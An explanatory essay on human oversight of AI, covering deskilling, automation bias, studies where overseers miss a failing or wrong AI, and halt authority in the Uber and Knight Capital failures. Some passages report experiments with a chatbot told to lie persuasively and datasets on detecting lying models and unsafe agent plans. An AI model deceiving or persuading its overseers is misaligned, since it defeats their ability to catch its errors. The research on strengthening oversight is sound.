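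Teaching people how a particular AI fails could be very valuable. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of scans overall but on only half of those showing metal implants. A radiologist with a d' of 2 who treats these scans like any others will catch 46% of the AI's errors on them. If she knows about the weakness, she will catch 84% without getting any better at reading scans, because she no longer needs nine-to-one evidence to overrule the AI. In 100 such scans, the number of wrong labels left after her review falls from 28 to 16, even though she also rejects more correct ones.

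There is little evidence on how much of this benefit real training delivers. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI literacy, worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For three of the cases, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice given to one group. That group reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered advice, so the training didn't make physicians immune to bad advice. But the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done much worse.

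The programme also taught general AI literacy, which the EU's AI Act requires, but a radiologist can't learn about metal implants from a general warning that AI makes mistakes. A hospital also can't assume that she will learn about them on the job. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. To teach a system's weak points, an employer will probably have to collect and show overseers examples of its errors. The collection will also need updating, because a new version of the software may have different faults.

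### Losing a skill

An overseer may lose her skill through lack of practice once a machine does the work, a process called deskilling. Even a small loss could make oversight much less effective. In the table above, a reviewer whose unaided accuracy falls from 84% to 77% catches 24% of the AI's errors instead of 46%.

Most evidence of deskilling in real medical work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

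In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared non-AI colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

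Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

This was an observational study, and the two periods differed in more than the use of AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

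Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the first problem. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers reply that the later patients included more men and more people under sedation, both of which would normally raise the detection rate. They also chose a short period because experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in six months for unrelated reasons.

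Another of their figures gives reason for doubt. In the later period, colonoscopies with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% that the same clinics had achieved without AI. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors it had already made worse. But we would also expect lower detection, with and without AI, if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were overworked.

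Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after its removal. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The researchers recorded the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

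| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp runs from a fall of 24% to a rise of 12%, so a lasting loss as large as the one in the Polish study looks unlikely. The comparison isn't exact, because the Norwegian study counted larger polyps by eye and the Polish study counted adenomas.

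Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors still used AI on other days while researchers were measuring their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the Polish effect is real, it may be a temporary habit of waiting for AI to point things out. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was helping them.

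Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, suggest that doctors may also put less effort into spotting growths and more into other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied, fairly, that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs trials to test whether the effect is real.

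### Which skills fade

Longer disuse can do more lasting damage. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team examined accountants who had used an automated system, not an AI, for more than a decade. When the company removed the system, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite work by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. A pilot who takes over needs that skill, but she must first notice that the autopilot is wrong, which is a different skill. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can erode both skills. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument, the more a system does, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of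 the situation, until they are least prepared to intervene when it matters most.

The skills most at risk are presumably those the machine takes over completely. A radiologist who edits AI drafts still uses her knowledge of anatomy every day, but she may stop searching each scan systematically, which is how she would find a tumour the AI had missed.

### Skills that trainees never acquire

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people who learn a job with AI may never develop the skills they need to oversee it. An Anthropic experiment described in Scientific American supports this concern. Researchers gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the engineers who had the assistant averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%.

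The engineers with the assistant did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill that someone overseeing a coding agent needs most. One quiz after one task is weak evidence about a whole career, and people may learn more from an assistant if they ask it for explanations. But the trial was randomised, so it is stronger evidence of cause and effect than either colonoscopy study.

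The results for the less experienced Norwegian doctors were more mixed. They found more polyps with AI, and their later unaided performance was no worse than before. But trainees normally improve with practice, and about 17 months passed, on average, between the first phase and the last. After adjusting for which doctor did each examination, the researchers found that the group had barely improved. Without a comparison group that never used AI, nobody can tell whether AI slowed their learning or they had already reached a plateau.

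The Norwegian results suggest that experts who have lost a skill through disuse can recover it quickly, but a few practice sessions won't replace years of training for a trainee who never learned to search a scan. The trainee's problem is also harder to detect. A hospital can compare an expert's unaided results with her own record from before the AI arrived, but a trainee has no such record. Her results with AI help may look excellent, and she may not realise that she lacks the skill.

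Most of today's senior radiologists learned to read scans without AI, so a hospital can rely on their skill for some years even if it trains nobody else properly. When they retire, that hospital will lose the people who can oversee the AI well and teach others to do so.

### Practice without AI

The usual proposal is regular practice with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for doctors, either in routine work or in simulation. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends it for other professions, using the example of pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot. It argues that employers should require this practice instead of leaving it to individuals.

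The evidence that regular practice without AI preserves skill is weaker than the remedy's popularity suggests. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without it. If AI did make them worse, that much practice didn't prevent the decline. Passport officers also match faces by eye throughout their careers without getting better at it.

Both cases suggest that unaided practice needs feedback. A radiologist could read old scans with known outcomes, then see at once what she missed. This would also let the hospital measure her unaided skill, which van de Sande and colleagues want audited separately from her performance with AI.

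Using old scans also avoids the harm that switching off a useful AI during real work can do to patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that figure is right, a clinic that does 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI will miss adenomas in about eight more patients than if it had used AI for all of them. The harm is smaller if, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, the trials overstated the benefit.

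For trainees, the order of learning may matter more than the amount of practice. A hospital could have them read scans unaided until they reach a set standard, and only then give them the AI. This would delay help for the doctors who seem to gain most from it, as the less experienced Norwegians did, so a supervisor would have to check their early work closely.

Practising without AI trains only skill at the task itself. A radiologist who reads old scans alone learns nothing about where the AI tends to fail or when to overrule it, and if the AI becomes better than any expert, her unaided skill may no longer be enough to find its errors. She also needs to practise on scans the AI has read, including some it misread, with feedback on which errors she caught and which correct readings she rejected.

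## Deference to the AI's answer

A radiologist who would find a tumour on her own can miss it if the AI has labelled the scan normal. This is automation bias, which Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described in 1996 as using a machine's output as a shortcut in place of "vigilant information-seeking and processing". Unlike complacency, automation bias concerns how people use the machine's answer.

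If an AI is right about 90% of scans and a radiologist has no evidence of her own, she should accept its answer, and doing so isn't a bias. Deference becomes a problem when the AI's answer also changes how much evidence she gathers or how she interprets it.

### How the answer changes her judgement

Suppose this AI calls a scan normal, so the odds are nine to one that it is. But the scan has a faint shadow which, judged by itself, is 20 times as likely on an abnormal scan as on a normal one. Together, these give odds of 20 to nine that the scan is abnormal, a probability of about 69%, so the radiologist should overrule the AI.

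She can go wrong by anchoring, which means letting a first answer pull her later judgements towards it. After reading "normal", she finds the shadow less suspicious than she otherwise would, perhaps only five times as likely on an abnormal scan as on a normal one. The odds that the scan is abnormal are then five to nine, so she accepts the AI's answer. In effect, she has counted the AI's opinion twice, once as advice and once in her reading of the scan.

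She may also search the scan less carefully because the AI has already read it, and so miss the shadow. Or she may see the shadow and judge it correctly, but then assume the mistake is hers because the AI is usually right.

A remedy for one cause of deference may do nothing for another. If a radiologist has to record her own answer before she sees the AI's, she has to search the scan and can't anchor on the AI's answer. But she can still doubt herself once she sees it.

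### The earlier baseline

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), summarising this analysis in *Confirmation bias*, report that combinations tended to lose on decisions and gain on creating content. Combinations usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but beat both when the people were better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

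These averages can't show how much of the loss comes from automation bias. A team does worse than the AI alone if people overturn the AI's right answers, and worse than the people alone if they adopt its wrong ones. To tell these errors apart, an experiment has to score people separately on cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

### A failing AI that few people noticed

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI that users have been told is accurate starts to fail. They asked 48 people (18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors still in training and 11 experienced doctors) to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its recommendations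 by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half recorded their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change it, a procedure called cognitive forcing. Neither group learned whether its answers were right.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The unaided first answers in the cognitive forcing group showed no significant decline, so the sounds hadn't become harder. In the last three blocks, participants corrected some of the AI's errors, which made their final answers more accurate than its recommendations but still less accurate than the unaided answers.

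Only six of the 48 reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said it had got worse.

It seems astonishing that people could miss an AI going from 90% to 0%. But without feedback, the main sign of a failing AI is that it disagrees with you more often. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of the sounds on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's:

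| Block | AI's correct recommendations (of 10) | Disagreements she should expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.0 |

Disagreements between the doctor and the AI start at between two and three in ten and reach only five in ten by the third block, so the rise is easy to miss. Eight in ten is harder to overlook, but it could mean either that the AI has failed or that the doctor is bad at the task. If someone has told her that the AI is 96% accurate, she will find it more plausible that she is the one making the mistakes.

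The participants' ratings fit that account. In the cognitive forcing group, confidence in their own first answers had dropped significantly by the third block, even though those answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI didn't drop significantly until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people questioned their own judgement instead of the AI's.

Cognitive forcing didn't help. In the last block, the people who had recorded their own answers first were right 52% of the time, and the others were right 65% of the time. The effect of the AI's decline differed significantly between the groups over the whole experiment, but this isn't enough to conclude that cognitive forcing does harm. Each group had only 24 people, their scores varied widely, and a simple t-test on the last block alone gives a p-value of about 0.09.

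The experiment has other limits. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, and it is unclear how much this mismatch contributed to the result. Real faults are usually subtler than a decline to 0%, and doctors in practice can examine the patient. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, although experience made no detectable difference to the results.

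### Recording a judgement first

Before this experiment, cognitive forcing was among the better-supported remedies for automation bias. The idea came from medicine and aviation, and researchers often use the term for anything that interrupts quick acceptance of an answer, such as a checklist or a rule that a doctor must name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that such measures reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when people made single, unconnected decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an experiment in which asking people to consider why the AI might be wrong significantly reduced over-reliance. But people tended to find the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome, so it is doubtful that a busy hospital would keep using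 them.

*AI Watchdog* also cites another failure besides Schlicker and colleagues' result. In an experiment, 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were at risk of becoming violent, and none of the three kinds of forcing reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. Forcing failed especially with people low in "need for cognition", meaning people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, even though they are presumably the people who most need a push to think.

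A likely reason for the mixed record is that cognitive forcing prevents anchoring and makes people search for information, but doesn't reduce their self-doubt. If so, it should work best for people who have good reason to trust their first answer. It might do little for a trainee listening to ambiguous heart sounds alongside a machine with a stated accuracy of 96%.

A person's recorded answer could still be useful even if they later defer to the AI. A hospital could send every case where the first answer and the AI's answer differ to a second reader who has seen neither. In the table's example, the second reader would get about a quarter of cases while the AI was working and 80% after it had failed. Schlicker and colleagues add that independent assessments may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, but take more time per case.

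### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

If self-doubt is the problem, people need some way to find out who was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much difference finding out makes. Their participants, mostly psychology undergraduates, answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

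The table gives the share of students who adopted the chatbot's answer in that last conversation:

| Last question | Feedback after each answer? | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

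When students got no feedback, whether the chatbot's first four answers were all wrong made no significant difference to how often they followed its fifth. Students who had talked to the bad chatbot had still noticed something, because when they were unsure about the questions, they rated it as wrong more often than students who had talked to the good one.

Feedback lowered trust in the bad chatbot, but it could also increase deference. Among students who were confident and correct, those who had seen the chatbot proved right four times gave up the right answer on its advice more often than those who had received no feedback (67% against 38%). A good record makes the first error more dangerous, much as it did for the radiologists in the mammography experiment, who saw ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones began.

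Trust in AI also seems to start high. In a fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, a chatbot persuaded people in 83% of conversations and a human adviser in 65%. The gap was already there in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record. Nobody told the participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI, but 94% of those who had talked to the AI guessed correctly.

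Unlike most medical software, these chatbots were trying to persuade. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single line stating the AI's answer, only 17% of students gave up an answer they were confident about, compared with 42% after a conversation. A bare label such as "normal" may therefore sway a radiologist less than a fluent report with arguments for it.

The students who were given feedback got it within seconds. An overseer who gets feedback late or never is in the same position as the students who were given none.

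### Accuracy when the AI is wrong

Most tests of AI assistance measure whether people become more accurate overall. For an overseer, accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong matters more, because those are the only cases where she can improve on its answer. Assistance can raise one of these accuracies while lowering the other.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 3,957 items, using 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. In tasks resembling the oversight of AI systems, raters checked facts, judged whether an agent's plan was safe, and looked for signs that a model was lying. For each item, the researchers took the most common answer from a committee of three raters.

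Some raters worked alone. Others saw three possible answers from Sonnet, an Anthropic model, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, so that raters wouldn't simply pick the one it favoured. The table compares the two groups, with items sorted by whether Sonnet, answering by itself, had been right. (The figures for items it got right follow from the others.)

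| | Share of items | Committees working alone | Committees shown three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 65.3% | 76.2% correct | 83.5% correct |
| Sonnet wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% correct | 20.6% correct |
| All items | 100% | 62.5% correct | 61.7% correct |

The help made the committees' answers much more like Sonnet's, although the bottom row shows almost no difference. For every 1,000 items, the committees got about 48 more right where Sonnet was right and about 56 fewer right where it was wrong, so they lost almost half their value as a second opinion on Sonnet.

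(Accuracy on these items isn't quite the same as a catch rate, since a committee can reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong one.)

A different kind of help had a similar result. Gemini, a Google model, split each task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was sure of and left the rest to the rater. With this help, committees correctly judged 21.8% of the items Gemini had got wrong, compared with 36.2% without help, though their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 64.5%. The division of labour did not fully work as intended, because on one dataset Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions itself and raters were mostly reviewing its answers.

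Committees working alone recognised 89.7% of the agents' unsafe plans. This fell to 81.2% with three suggested answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions, while accuracy on safe plans rose. In signal detection terms, the committees had adopted a stricter criterion for calling a plan unsafe.

Showing raters alternative answers didn't solve the problem either. On the dataset about lying models, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one.

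Shi and colleagues don't claim that the help caused these differences. They ran each condition as a separate online study, and their records don't show that people were assigned at random. Some groups were small, and only 11 people judged the agents' plans without help. Nobody knows how many raters looked things up online. On two of the datasets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted raters, so Sonnet didn't always give bad advice on the items it got wrong on its own.

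Small mistakes can also distort a comparison like this. At one stage, one dataset had about seven unaided ratings per question and only three assisted ones. Because larger committees vote more accurately, the help looked worse than it was until the researchers corrected the imbalance. But the drop in accuracy where the AI was wrong is large and appears with both kinds of help, so only a big difference between the groups would explain it.

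An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, suggests a milder problem. It gave people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, on questions where the model had little confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were right. Where they were wrong, the gain was a statistically insignificant 5.3 points, so the suggestions did no visible harm but did little to help people catch errors.

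### The potential that nobody has realised

In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, and committees working alone were right on another 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong. Someone who always chose the right source would therefore score 78.0%, well above either source alone. For the committees that saw three answers, the same sum is only about 72.4%, because they corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors.

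It is hard to know when to believe the people over the model. The committees were wrong on 15.5% of items where Sonnet was right, so always using their answers would add more errors than it corrected. Shi and colleagues tried to choose between the two by confidence, for example by using the human answer whenever the model was unsure. Across 260 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure, even the method that turned out best in each case scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the people or the model alone, whichever was better.

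Sonnet's stated confidence was too weak a guide to whether its answers were right. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet had stated more confidence in the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement among the human raters was an even weaker guide, at 64%.

The 78.0% is probably also higher than what is achievable. Suppose an AI is right on 65% of yes-or-no questions and its partner answers by tossing a coin. The coin will be right on half of the AI's errors, so always choosing the right source would give 82.5%, even though the coin toss adds no information. The raters in this study did far better than chance, but some of their 12.7% must have been lucky guesses, which no method could identify in advance.

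### Opposing arguments, explanations and evidence

Showing people an argument for the other answer might make them less likely to defer to an AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban. Participants could question a chatbot that they knew was usually but not always right. It answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants first read its arguments for both answers.

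The arguments brought no significant gain overall. But participants who read them moved less towards the chatbot's answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating.

Across both groups, people reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the chatbot itself switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, or about one in five of the chatbot's errors, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from its replies. This method depends on the AI contradicting itself, which a better or more deceptive AI might not do.

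A second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each checked 48 answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with about 20 minutes of online research per answer. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. The same was true of the freelancers who could earn $15 for every correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and each one that checks out makes the conclusion seem more reliable. A radiologist who confirms that a draft has the right patient, lung and earlier scan may feel that she has checked it, although none of these details helps establish whether the shadow is a tumour.

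Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who saw one, and two of them scored higher than anyone in that larger group. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that the AI's answer added little to 20 minutes of independent work.

The usual proposal for helping people check an AI is to have it explain its answers, but the evidence that this works is mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, even wrong ones. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. If an AI marks a suspected fracture with an arrow, a radiologist can check it in seconds. But if the explanation is "the overall texture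 suggests malignancy", she has to read the whole scan to check it, which takes as much effort as reading the scan without the AI.

Feedback may also affect whether explanations help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. Explanations were associated with better results than the person or the AI achieved alone when people also learned how their decisions had turned out, and with worse results when they didn't. The comparison is between different experiments, so another difference between them could be responsible. But it makes sense that people need to see some explanations fail before they can tell good ones from bad.

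Another option is to show people the AI's evidence but withhold its conclusion. Shi and colleagues describe a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw only its search results. Similarly, in Benk and Miller's word-theme experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as people working alone. For a radiologist, this could mean software that marks regions worth a second look without offering a diagnosis. This would keep her from anchoring on the software's diagnosis, but she might still neglect unmarked regions.

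### Needless correction

An overseer who resists the AI can also replace right answers with wrong ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, an overseer who corrects half of its errors but wrongly changes 6% of its correct answers adds more errors than she removes.

People using an AI often get questions wrong that it answered correctly. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right on nine sounds out of ten, but participants using it averaged only 81%. Even if none of them caught its single error, they must have rejected at least 9% of its correct recommendations. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who questioned the chatbot scored 71%, below the 75% it achieved alone, and they were wrong on about 18% of the questions it had got right.

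Whether people correct an AI can also depend on the direction of its error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. Each saw a list showing which of the five answers were right. Some teachers reviewed work that deserved 8, which made the mark too harsh, and others reviewed work that deserved 2, which made it too lenient.

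When work had been graded too harshly, teachers' own marks were about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had graded it, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, this distance was 22% larger with the AI label. When the original mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. So the teachers deferred more to a harsh AI than to a harsh colleague, and there was no sign that they over-corrected the AI.

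The reason isn't clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers' views of the grader's ability and sense of responsibility. But they asked for those views after the teachers had chosen their marks, and on average the teachers rated AI graders as less able than human ones in both situations.

Every mark in the experiment was wrong, so the results can't show how often teachers would have changed a right one. That matters because remedies for deference have to be judged on right answers too. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment with freelancers, half the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list made them less likely to believe GPT-4 when it was right, but not when it was wrong.

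## Authority and willingness to stop the system

An overseer who has spotted an error and trusts her own judgement still has to act on it. Suppose the radiologist becomes convinced that the AI is mixing up patients and that the hospital should switch it off. She needs a working way to stop it, permission to do so, some assurance that her managers won't punish her if she is wrong, and a reason to want to act. Any of these can be missing while the others are in place.

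### The brake in the Uber test car

The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash could take control of the car by braking, steering or pushing down a red knob, and it was her job to do so in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The safety driver spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

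Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Uber's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had designed this pause because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The driver was supposed to take over during the pause, but the software didn't alert her when the pause began.

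Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. If a second person had been in the car and had also looked away for a third of the trip, at unrelated moments, nobody would have been watching the road for about a ninth of it. The share could have been higher, because the second person also had to use a laptop, or lower, because a colleague in the next seat would have made it harder for the driver to watch television.

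Uber had cameras facing its drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 drivers using their phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed executives and lawyers. He warned that some backup drivers seemed poorly vetted or trained and that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (Leftlane News, 2018) reported that he also proposed putting a second person back in each car.

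Miller understood the danger and was willing to speak up, but there is no sign that he could suspend testing himself. After the crash, Uber restored the second person and introduced "concern reporting", which lets any employee ask for testing to stop. That is an improvement, although someone else still decides whether to grant the request.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had people who could see that something was wrong but no rule about when to pull the plug. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, set out what happened in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

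In July 2012, a technician installing new software failed to copy it to one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the stock exchanges. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched the old program on, so when trading opened on 1 August, orders with that setting started it again. The program also no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling to fill the same 212 small customer orders over and over.

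Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error. Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large unexplained positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen showed the positions but not the limits, so they had to remember the limits. Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders.

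For about 45 minutes, Knight's technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started the old program on those servers too. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had traded more than 397 million shares, and it lost over $460 million.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The technicians evidently had enough access to remove software from the servers, but nobody had told them in advance when they were permitted to cut off customers' orders. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to give overseers the necessary authority, but Knight's staff would also have needed to know when to use it.

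### When a halt is worth the cost

Stopping a system that is working properly also does harm. Let q be the chance that the system is really failing, L the loss that a halt would then prevent, and W the cost of halting it needlessly. On average, a halt is worthwhile when:

qL > (1 − q)W

Rearranging gives the lowest chance of a real fault that justifies a halt:

q > W / (W + L)

Knight's losses averaged about $10 million for each minute of trading, so stopping ten minutes earlier might have saved around $100 million. The cost of a needless halt in this table is invented:

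| Loss a halt would prevent | Cost of a needless halt | Halt if the chance of a real fault is above |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | 1% |
| $10 million | $1 million | 9% |
| $1 million | $1 million | 50% |

In the top row, Knight could have made 100 needless trading halts for every real fault and still broken even. Its staff didn't know how much they stood to lose, but an unexplained position growing by the minute was a strong sign that the loss could be large.

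Making halts less disruptive also makes it reasonable to halt on weaker evidence. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares, and the faulty router handled 1% or a little more, so disconnecting only the router would have cost much less than closing the whole firm. An automatic limit would have been better still, because nobody would have had to decide under pressure. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of its other trading strategies.

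Needless halts can be dangerous as well as expensive. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may cause the driver behind to hit it, so Uber's engineers had a problem to solve. But their solution relied on the test car's driver without telling her she was needed. When Uber later removed the one-second pause, it saw no increase in false alarms. By then, however, it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour instead of 45, so the result may not hold at higher speeds.

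### Protection from punishment

The person who decides whether to halt a system weighs the consequences for herself as well as for her employer. Suppose one of Knight's technicians expects the same reprimand for a needless halt as for ignoring a real fault. By the formula above, she will wait until a fault is more likely than not, although her employer would want her to act when the probability is only 1%. If colleagues would share the blame for doing nothing, she may wait even longer.

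A good rule would protect an overseer from punishment only for halts that were reasonable on the evidence available at the time. If she were promised that no halt would ever be punished, she could stop the system whenever she felt nervous.

The best-known evidence of how fear and deference keep people from speaking up comes from aviation. Specialists call the difference in status between a captain and a junior crew member an authority gradient. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off without clearance while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear of the runway, and the captain said it was and continued the take-off. The collision killed 583 people.

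In 1994 the NTSB reviewed 37 major US airline accidents in which crew errors played a part. In 31 of them, someone had failed to monitor or challenge another crew member's mistake. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take about equal turns. This fits the idea that junior crew members find it hard to correct a captain, but captains may also take the controls on more difficult flights. The review also leaves out flights on which someone spoke up and prevented an accident.

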